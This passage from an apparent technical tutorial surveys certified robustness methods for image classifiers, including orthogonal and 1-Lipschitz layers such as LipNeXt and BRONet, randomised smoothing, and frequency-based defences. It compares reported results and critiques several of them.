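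Skew orthogonal convolution, or SOC, uses the matrix exponential,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

which is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. In *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), the free numbers are an ordinary filter. Flipping the filter in both directions, swapping its input and output channels and subtracting the result from the original gives a convolution with a skew-symmetric matrix. Multiplying by A then just means convolving once more, so the layer needs no Fourier transform.

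The computer sums only the first k terms of the series, and Singla and Feizi proved that the resulting error is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!. With 12 terms and a norm of at most 1.8, this bound is about 0.0000024. The drawback is that the original layer repeats these convolutions for every picture, even after training. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) reduced the work in training by computing the weight gradient with a single convolution. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) offers many of these layers through one interface and constructs its orthogonal convolutions explicitly as filters.

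Li and colleagues built orthogonal convolutions from projections in 2019. Their method, BCOP, splits the channels into two complementary parts, leaves one in place, shifts the other by one pixel, and chains many such steps. They also found that training is obstructed because the set of orthogonal convolutions falls into separate pieces, and gradient descent can't jump from one to another. There are 2(K − 1)n + 2 pieces for filters of width K on one-dimensional data with n channels, or 258 for a width of 3 and 64 channels. Doubling the number of channels makes a single piece sufficient, but requires four times as many weights.

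LOT, from 2022, multiplies a free matrix V by (VᵀV)^(−1/2), which sets all its singular values to 1. Computing the inverse square root takes repeated approximation, and Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found that this can fail to produce an orthogonal layer even at 64-bit precision. Their own layer, BRO, avoids the approximation with

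W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), a mirror reflection. With more columns, W reverses several directions at once and leaves the rest alone. One BRO layer can therefore produce only some orthogonal matrices, but a stack of them can do more.

### Layers that may shrink their input

Three other designs guarantee a norm of at most 1 without insisting on orthogonality. In almost-orthogonal layers, or AOL, which Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, the weights are a free matrix P with rescaled columns. The scaling factor for column i is

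Dᵢᵢ = (sum over j of |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

If the columns of P are at right angles, the rescaling only sets their lengths to 1, so diag(3, 0.5) becomes the identity matrix. Columns that are not at right angles to each other get smaller factors, which leave them shorter than 1. For a P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values become 1 and 0.41. The program can compute the rescaled weights once after training and then use them like any other weights.

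The convex potential layer, CPL, is a residual block with the formula

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Its derivative is I − 2WᵀEW/‖W‖², where E is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀEW/‖W‖² lie between 0 and 1, so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1, and the block cannot amplify. With a single weight of 1 and b = 0, the block is again −|x|. SLL keeps this form but replaces the division by ‖W‖² with column scaling like AOL's and adds some learned factors.

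### Speed and memory in the 2024 comparison

Papers on these layers used different networks and training times, which made their results hard to compare. Prach and colleagues trained all seven kinds in the same architecture for 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They tried four sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million weights. For each kind, the table shows the size with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Accuracies are in per cent, and speeds are relative to ordinary convolutions.

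| Layer | Clean | Certified | Training speed | Extra work after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.9 | 66.3 | About 3 times slower | Several convolutions |
| CPL | 76.8 | 65.2 | Slightly slower | A second convolution |
| LOT | 76.6 | 64.6 | Much slower | Fourier transforms |
| SLL | 75.3 | 62.8 | Similar in small networks | A second convolution |
| AOL | 73.7 | 61.5 | Similar in small networks | None |
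| BCOP | 74.6 | 61.5 | Much slower | None |
| Cayley | 74.2 | 61.1 | Much slower | Fourier transforms |

Cayley and LOT store a matrix for every frequency, so their memory use grows with image size as well as with the number of channels. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL as the best compromise, and SOC where time and memory were plentiful. They also noticed that the layers with a built-in identity path (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the rest.

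These rankings are now mostly history. They reflect a fixed budget of 24 hours, and later networks are both larger and more accurate.

### LiResNet and BRONet

The training program for LiResNet (2023) estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block by power iteration and adds the product of these estimates to the loss as a penalty, rather than forcing each layer to have norm 1. Certification then divides the margin by this product. This method is flexible and takes fairly little compute, but a certificate is sound only if the final estimate has converged.

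Lai and colleagues compared convolutional layers by swapping them into LiResNet and keeping the rest of the architecture fixed. They trained every version with a new loss of their own and 4 million added computer-generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 76.4% with LOT and 78.3% with BRO, and the other five kinds of layer were in between. LiResNet's own penalised layers reached 78.1%. Memory limits restricted Lai and colleagues to two layers of LOT and six of Cayley, compared with twelve of BRO, so differences in depth account for part of this small spread.

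BRONet combines BRO layers with a loss that stops rewarding the network for widening an image's margin once the margin is large enough. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from LiResNet's 35.3% to 37.6%. Of that 2.3-point gain, 1.3 points came from the loss, 0.5 from a different pooling operation and 0.5 from the BRO layers. By 2025, the choice among good 1-Lipschitz layers mattered less for accuracy than for how large a network researchers could train with the compute available.

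### LipNeXt: training on orthogonal matrices directly

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, to remove that overhead. Its weight matrices start orthogonal, and every training step multiplies each of them by a small rotation. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights stay in the set of orthogonal matrices, called the orthogonal manifold, and LipNeXt needs no free matrix or conversion formula.

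An ordinary gradient step would leave it at once. Adding 0.1 to the top-left entry of the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) stretches its first column to a length of 1.06. For an orthogonal matrix X and the gradient G of the loss with respect to it, LipNeXt uses only the part of the gradient that describes a rotation,

A = −η (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,

with step size η, and updates X to X exp(A). As in the popular optimiser Adam, running averages of past gradients smooth the steps.

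LipNeXt approximates the exponential with the first few terms of its series, because computing it exactly at every step would take too long. A few terms are enough because η is only about 0.001 in large networks, which keeps A small. If the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. It adds the A³ term for norms up to 0.25 and the A⁴ term for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential for anything larger. The whole update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications. SOC cannot use such a short series because its exponent has to describe the entire matrix, while LipNeXt's describes only the latest change.

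The missing terms cause a small error at each step. In two dimensions, an update with norm 0.05 stretches every vector by about 2 parts in 10 million, and 100,000 such steps would add up to about 2%. LipNeXt corrects this drift once per epoch (one pass through the training set). It decomposes each matrix into UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and replaces it with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

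LipNeXt also stabilises training by adapting Lookahead, a technique that regularly moves the weights back to the midpoint between their current and earlier values. Averaging two orthogonal matrices directly would shrink them. For example, the average of no rotation and a quarter-turn reduces every length to 71%. LipNeXt therefore adds up the updates since the earlier matrix and applies half of their sum. Removing the once-per-epoch correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and removing Lookahead lowered it to 72.4%.

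### Shifts in place of convolutions

These updates work for matrices but not for convolutional filters, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for filters. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem. A convolution with one channel, one-pixel steps and circular padding preserves the length of every input if and only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign.

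A layer that applies a single filter with three weights a, b and c in a row can preserve length only if one weight is 1 or −1 and the others are zero. A picture with a single bright pixel produces a copy of the filter as output. Two pictures with different bright pixels are at right angles to each other, and a length-preserving layer must keep their outputs at right angles too. If the pixels are two positions apart, the copies overlap in only one place, which gives ac = 0, so a or c is zero. If c is zero, the condition for neighbouring pixels is ab = 0, so only one weight can be nonzero, and it must be 1 or −1 to preserve length. The same argument applies if a is zero.

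The same argument works in two dimensions, but only if the copies do not also overlap by wrapping around the edge of the picture. For a k by k filter, the picture must be at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high. Hu and colleagues omit this condition, and their theorem fails without it. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every length on a row of three pixels, and combining it with itself gives a 3 by 3 filter that does the same on a 3 by 3 picture. Their proof also treats an inequality as an equality, which does not follow from its premises. Neither problem affects LipNeXt itself, because shifts preserve length on pictures of any size.

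With several channels, orthogonal convolutions can do much more than shift, and LipNeXt recovers part of this freedom by mixing channels. One block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, S is the shift, p is a learned pattern that marks positions in the picture, b is a constant and σ is the activation. Because R comes before the shift and Rᵀ after it, the block shifts learned combinations of channels instead of the same fixed ones every time. This is essentially the basic step of BCOP, in which one projection of the channels stays put and the rest moves.

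The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At the end of the network, a pooling step replaces each channel's grid with its ℓ2 length, which also cannot amplify a change.

Hu and colleagues tested these choices with a network of 256 million weights on CIFAR-10. Without any shift, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could not compare neighbouring pixels. Shifting all channels gave 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then kept the original positions. Other changes had smaller effects, with accuracy at 72.6% when zero padding replaced circular padding and 72.7% when MinMax replaced absolute values. Differences this small could be partly chance, since there is no measure of variation between training runs.

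### Certified accuracy without extra data

The next table gives results, in per cent, from the comparisons by Lai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues for networks trained only on the standard CIFAR images. Most of the older networks are larger than those in the 24-hour test, so the figures differ from that test's. The last column gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, and the other columns are for CIFAR-10.

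| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 29.2 |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 33.7 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 36.7 |
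| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 40.2 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 44.1 |

The large LipNeXt has the best clean accuracy and the best certified accuracy at 36/255, but at 108/255 AOL (49.0%) and SLL (47.1%) are both ahead of it. AOL's clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower than LipNeXt's, and much of that difference probably comes from a loss setting that emphasises large margins. The small LipNeXt is the fairest model to compare with BRONet because they have similar numbers of weights. Their clean accuracy is nearly equal, and LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy grows from 0.6 points at 36/255 to 3.4 points at 108/255.

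ImageNet is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, and the table gives clean and certified accuracy for each.

| Network | Weights | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, generated images added | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
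| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The larger LipNeXt has 23 times as many weights as the best BRONet, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a point higher. However, it used no generated images, and its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. The improvement at radius 1 is clearer, since LiResNet certified only 14.2% there. A clean accuracy of 57.0% is still 34 points below that of the best ordinary model, and training for the larger radius lowers it by another 16 points.

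The radii are also small for pictures of this size. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 36/255, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, changes each value by less than a tenth of a colour step. At radius 1, the change is about two thirds of a step.

### Generated images and larger networks

On CIFAR-10, a lack of training images limits large networks. Making LipNeXt bigger raised its clean accuracy but eventually lowered its certified accuracy, because the network fitted the training images too closely. Adding images from a diffusion model, a program that generates new pictures resembling its training data, largely solved this problem. These are the CIFAR-10 results in per cent:

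| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million weights | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet, 68 million weights | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

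The generated images raised both clean and certified accuracy, and helped most at the largest radius. They added 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255, far more than any change of layer did in Lai and colleagues' test. Doubling LipNeXt's size then added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 108/255.

More data will probably bring diminishing gains. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. The 4 million generated images amount to more than six doublings, but they added only 6 to 8 points at 36/255.

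Model size matters more on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes for a radius of 1. With 32 layers, increasing the channels from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth helped less, since going from 32 to 128 layers with 2,048 channels added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy.

Networks of this size are practical because LipNeXt trains quickly. On eight H100 graphics processors, the version with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many weights. LipNeXt is fast partly because it trains in a 16-bit number format. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

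Low precision also makes the certificates harder to trust, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic. If 64 matrices in a row had norm 1.001 instead of 1, the true bound on how much they could amplify a change would be 1.066, and every certified radius would be 6.6% too large. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. They also describe flaws that researchers found in the reference software for GloRo, an earlier method for training certified networks. The software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

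LipNeXt is still the newest classifier design in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial, and they know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies ℓ2 radii without limiting any layer. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The method works with any classifier, however large, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it alongside Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for ℓ2 perturbations. Its disadvantage is the computation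 each certificate needs, which Hu and colleagues put at thousands to tens of thousands of passes per picture. Most evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images. Because the probabilities are estimates, each certificate also has a small chance, usually below 0.1%, of being wrong. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass, and its certificate is deterministic. But the two approaches are mathematically close, because Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the picture, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ whatever the weights of the underlying classifier.

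## Smoothing, constraining and fixing filters

A limit on a layer's norm sets the same maximum growth factor for every pattern in the input. Other defences change which patterns the filters pass on. Many of these assume that people recognise objects by their broad shapes, while a network also uses fine detail that people hardly notice. If so, an attacker could hide changes in that detail, and a network whose filters ignored it would be harder to fool.

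### Frequency response

A filter's frequency response is the factor by which it scales a wave of each spatial frequency. A low-frequency wave changes slowly across the picture, and the highest frequency alternates from one pixel to the next. For a filter with weights w and a wave that advances by the angles a and b per pixel down and across the picture,

response(a, b) = | sum over l and m of w_lm · e^(i(al + bm)) |.

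The Laplacian kernel, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours, has rows (0, −1, 0), (−1, 4, −1) and (0, −1, 0). On a flat picture the weights cancel and the output is zero. On a checkerboard that alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, every pixel has four neighbours of the opposite sign, so the output alternates between 0.08 and −0.08. The kernel's frequency response is 4 − 2 cos a − 2 cos b, where a and b are the horizontal and vertical frequencies in radians per pixel. This equals 0 for a flat picture, 4 for one-pixel stripes and 8 for a checkerboard. The 3 by 3 averaging filter leaves a flat picture unchanged and shrinks a checkerboard to 1/9 of its amplitude.

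With circular padding, these responses are the singular values of a single-channel convolution, because the waves are orthogonal and every image is a sum of them. The method of Sedghi and colleagues uses this fact. On a 32 by 32 grid, the Laplacian kernel has 1,024 singular values, and the largest, 8, is its spectral norm.

### Smoothing the first layer after training

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the best-known case for blaming high frequencies. They split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. For some images, a ResNet-18 correctly labelled the original and the high-frequency part, which looks almost empty to a person. It mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. They showed eight such images, which proves that the effect exists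 but not that it is common.

From this they derived a trade-off. If a network labels an image correctly but changes its prediction when the high frequencies are removed, it cannot be robust on that image at any budget large enough to allow their removal. This is true almost by definition, because the filtered image is itself an adversarial example.

The first layer acts directly on the pixels, so Wang and colleagues tried to make the network ignore high frequencies by smoothing that layer's kernels. Their rule adds a multiple ρ of the eight neighbouring weights to each weight,

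w_ij ← w_ij + ρ × (sum of the eight neighbours of w_ij),

and repeats the values at the edge where a neighbour is missing. It takes almost no computation and needs no further training.

At ρ = 1, the rule turns the Laplacian kernel into zeros. The centre becomes 4 − 4 = 0, and the side and corner weights also cancel when the kernel is padded by repeating its edge values. At this setting, the rule erases all but four independent combinations of the nine weights in a 3 by 3 kernel. It multiplies a constant kernel by 9 and a kernel with columns of 1, 0 and −1, which detects vertical edges, by 6. The rule thus removes information that the later layers were trained to use and rescales what remains.

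The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The budgets are in ℓ∞, and 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, ρ = 0.1 | 81.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, ρ = 0.5 | 67.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary, ρ = 1 | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
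| Adversarially trained, ρ = 1 | 63.8 | 33.7 | 17.5 | 13.1 |

Smoothing the ordinary network at ρ = 1 lowers clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raises accuracy under PGD only to 8.6%, below the 10% that a constant answer would get. Part of this small gain may be due to gradient masking rather than robustness, because larger kernels can lead to larger logits, which can leave PGD without a usable gradient. Accuracy also stays at 7.8% when the budget grows from 0.06 to 0.09, and an attack that doesn't succeed more often with a larger budget is one sign of gradient masking.

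For the adversarially trained network, smoothing lowers both clean accuracy and accuracy at the budget used in training. It raises accuracy only at larger budgets, and then only to 17.5% at 0.06 and 13.1% at 0.09. Wang and colleagues observed that adversarially trained networks have smoother kernels, but concluded that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust.

### The single Fourier attack

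A single wave might be enough to fool a network if waves are the input patterns that convolutions amplify most. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, proved that for a stack of convolutions with circular padding, one-pixel steps and no activations between them, the most amplified pattern is a wave of one frequency, mixed in some proportion across the colour channels. With larger steps, it is a combination of a few waves. The proof does not cover networks with ReLUs, so they tested those by experiment.

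The single Fourier attack adds the same wave to every picture. The attacker tries different frequencies on a batch of pictures and keeps the one that changes the most predicted labels. The attacker needs only those labels, not the weights, gradients or logits. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, one wave changed 82.3% of a WideResNet's predictions and 72.2% of a VGG network's. Random noise within the same limit changed 8.1% and 6.8%.

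On ImageNet, a single wave chosen jointly for four architectures changed between 34.6% and 49.7% of predictions at 10/255. Earlier perturbations that also work on many images, but require access to a trained network to create, changed between 45.5% and 64.8%.

Networks without convolutions were much less sensitive to single waves in most cases, which supports the idea that the weakness comes from the architecture. Small filters make this weakness harder to correct because the response of a 3 by 3 filter varies slowly with frequency. Training therefore cannot suppress the filter's response to one dangerous frequency without also weakening its response to nearby frequencies.

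The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly insensitive to the highest ones, so high frequencies were not always the most harmful. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, likewise found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

### Absum

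Limiting the spectral norm of every convolution reduces the effect of such waves, but calculating it at each step is slow. Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, looked for a penalty that takes no more computation than weight decay. Their derivation has three steps:

- If no input value may change by more than 1, an output value can change by at most the sum of the filter's absolute weights. This sum is also an upper bound on the spectral norm of a single-channel convolution. For the Laplacian kernel, both are 8.
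- Penalising the sum of absolute weights is ordinary ℓ1 regularisation. A penalty strong enough to give robustness pushes all the weights towards zero, and the network no longer learns well.
- After a ReLU, the inputs to the next convolution are never negative. Kanai and colleagues therefore replace the worst-case input by one where every value is 1. The output is then the plain sum of the weights, and the penalty is λ times its absolute value.

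The last step does not preserve the bound. A perturbation is the difference between two inputs, so it can be negative even if both inputs are positive. The sum of the weights is the filter's response to a flat picture, which is only one of its 1,024 singular values on a 32 by 32 grid. The Laplacian kernel amplifies a checkerboard eightfold, but Absum does not penalise it because its weights sum to zero. Kernel smoothing erases the Laplacian kernel and enlarges the constant kernel, which Absum pushes towards zero.

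The penalty has no gradient where the sum is zero, so the training program applies it as a separate correction after each ordinary update. It moves all the weights of a filter by the same amount, the learning rate times λ, in the direction that brings their sum closer to zero. If that would push the sum past zero, it subtracts the average weight from each weight instead, which makes the sum zero. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, each weight in a 3 by 3 filter moves by 0.01. A sum of 0.9 falls to 0.81 in one step and reaches zero after ten, unless the loss gradient raises it again. A filter whose sum is held at zero still has eight of its nine degrees of freedom.

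The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, from Kanai and colleagues' comparison of Absum with other penalties on a ResNet-18. The waves had a size of 10/255. For the transferred attack, they created adversarial examples on a second network, trained the same way from a different random start. They tuned the penalties separately for the last two columns, so the results in those columns come from different networks than the rest.

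| Penalty | Clean | Waves, average | Waves, worst frequency | Transferred PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.53 | 66.64 | 11.74 | 15.85 | 0.00 | 48.77 |
| ℓ1 | 93.41 | 66.44 | 15.64 | 15.66 | 1.43 | 49.45 |
| Weight decay | 94.73 | 69.09 | 11.44 | 18.48 | 1.87 | 49.38 |
| Absum | 89.69 | 79.05 | 53.90 | 26.29 | 0.00 | 49.39 |
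| Spectral norm clipping | 88.37 | 85.57 | 73.99 | 48.85 | 0.41 | 48.74 |

Absum is clearly effective against waves. At the most harmful frequency, it raises accuracy from 11.74% to 53.90%, but it lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Spectral norm clipping is even more effective, but it lowers clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and makes training take about ten times as long.

Absum also raises accuracy under the transferred attack by about 10 points, but this does not mean that fewer adversarial examples exist. Without adversarial training, PGD with full access reduced accuracy to 0.26% at 4/255, even with the penalty strength that worked best against it, and to 0% at 8/255. More likely, two networks trained with Absum share fewer weaknesses. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Absum lowered accuracy under the transferred attack to 49.11%, from 54.39% without any penalty.

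Absum helps against white-box PGD only when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it then raised accuracy by 0.62 points, no more than ℓ1 regularisation or weight decay did, and Kanai and colleagues trained each setting only once. The gain was larger on MNIST, where accuracy at a budget of 0.3 rose from 84.86% to 90.78%.

### Gabor filters

A stricter approach allows only filters of a prescribed shape. A Gabor filter is a wave inside a bell-shaped window, which makes it respond to edges and stripes of a particular width and direction. Neurons in the first stage of the visual cortex respond to similar patterns. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three of a network's first layers with filters of the form

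G(x′, y′) = e^(−σ²(x′² + γ²y′²)) · cos(λx′ + ψ),

where x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation. Training adjusts the window's narrowness σ and shape γ, the wave's frequency λ and position ψ, and a scale for each filter. The rotation angles are fixed. Eight rotated versions of a 5 by 5 filter take 12 numbers in this form, compared with 200 free weights. The layer applies every filter to every channel separately, and a second set of weights then mixes the results.

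Pérez and colleagues derived an upper bound on the norm of such a filter. The bound decreases towards 1 as σ grows, so they added a loss term that pushes σ up. But a very large σ narrows the window to a single pixel, and a one-pixel filter passes all frequencies equally, so it provides none of the smoothing that the high-frequency explanation calls for. The bound also leaves out the filter's scale and the weights that mix the channels, and training can increase both to compensate.

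Restricting the filters' shape reduced clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network fell from 92.03% to 91.35%, and the largest loss in the main comparison was 3.05 points, for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. Apparent robustness increased under PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts at 8/255, where the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 23.63% to 30.11% with Gabor layers and to 30.69% with the added loss term.

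This gain is hard to believe because the unprotected network kept 23.63% accuracy, whereas Kanai and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 kept 0.00% at the same budget. The ordinary VGG16 still kept 13.88% at 16/255, so its gradients were probably a poor guide to adversarial examples, and the Gabor layers may only have made them less useful to the attack. Where the attack clearly worked, the layers barely helped, raising accuracy from 2.38% to 2.92% for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and from 1.02% to 1.03% for one on SVHN.

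The gains from Gabor layers are more credible when the networks are also adversarially trained, because the baseline is less suspicious. Gabor layers with the added loss term raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained VGG16 from 41.95% to 44.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.49% to 19.41% on CIFAR-100. Pérez and colleagues report no AutoAttack or adaptive attack results for these networks, so even these small gains are uncertain.

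*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the later use of Gabor layers in object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. It reports improvements of up to 50% under attack.

### VOneNet and random filters

VOneNet keeps the first stage of the network entirely fixed during training. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) noticed that networks with a layer resembling the primary visual cortex of primates were more robust to adversarial attacks. They therefore put a model of that part of the brain in front of an ordinary network and trained only the rest.

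*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end as having 512 channels. Its Gabor filters have directions, frequencies and sizes that are drawn at random from distributions measured in real neurons and then stay fixed. Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which respond to a pattern at a particular position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The last step adds random noise modelled on the variability of neurons.

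The DiCarlo Lab, where VOneNets were developed, reports on its software page that they outperform the networks they are built on by 18% on a benchmark combining white-box attacks with common corruptions such as blur. The figure therefore does not show how much of the gain is adversarial robustness. The noise in VOneNets also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, so their robustness is harder to measure.

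Dapello and colleagues added control experiments with stronger attacks after reviewers raised questions. In the comments NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer supported acceptance but remained "somewhat skeptical", partly because there was no clear explanation of why the front end should help.

Adversarial examples do not seem to work mainly through high frequencies. If they did, removing the high-frequency Gabor filters from the front end should make the network more robust to white-box attacks. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing them makes the network less robust, although it improves accuracy on blurred images.

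Random filters that are not modelled on the brain raise similar problems. If the designer draws them once and keeps them, a white-box attacker knows their values and can follow the gradient through them. Randomness alone gives no protection, since Daniely and Mehalel proved that convolutional networks made entirely of random filters have small adversarial perturbations. If the network draws new filters for every picture, a fair test has to average over draws, as Athalye and colleagues did when they broke stochastic activation pruning.

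### Do adversarial examples depend on high frequencies?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, argue for the high-frequency explanation with a proof and measurements. They prove that the ℓ1 size of a perturbation, the sum of its absolute changes, is at least as large as the change it makes to the lowest frequency. They infer that an attacker who wants to keep the perturbation small should prefer high frequencies. But the proof gives no reason to prefer any frequency, because the same inequality holds for all of them, since no wave in the Fourier transform has a value larger than 1.

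Their measurements show that several attacks on an ordinary network change the middle and high frequencies most, relative to the strength of each frequency in the original picture. Natural pictures contain little high-frequency detail, so dividing by its strength makes the high-frequency changes look large. In a more convincing measurement, they removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the correct logit changed. The low frequencies accounted for a larger share of the effect in adversarially trained networks than in an ordinary one.

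The filters that adversarial training produces are consistent with this account. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two ResNet-20 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The adversarially trained network's filters were smoother, more alike across the three colours, and weaker at high frequencies. They also measured the ratio of the first layer's average output to its variation around that average. The ratio rose from 1.01 to 2.03 during ordinary training and from 1.00 to 6.36 during adversarial training.

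Adversarially trained networks therefore rely more on low frequencies, but ignoring high frequencies does not necessarily make a network robust, because attackers can use low frequencies too. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and calculated the frequencies of the successful perturbations. These were spread about evenly over all frequencies for the ordinary network but concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as in natural images.

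Yin and colleagues also added single waves with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who couldn't use high frequencies could still use many others. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high-frequency waves but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest frequencies. In 2019 Sharma and colleagues found that networks with leading defences were nearly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks.

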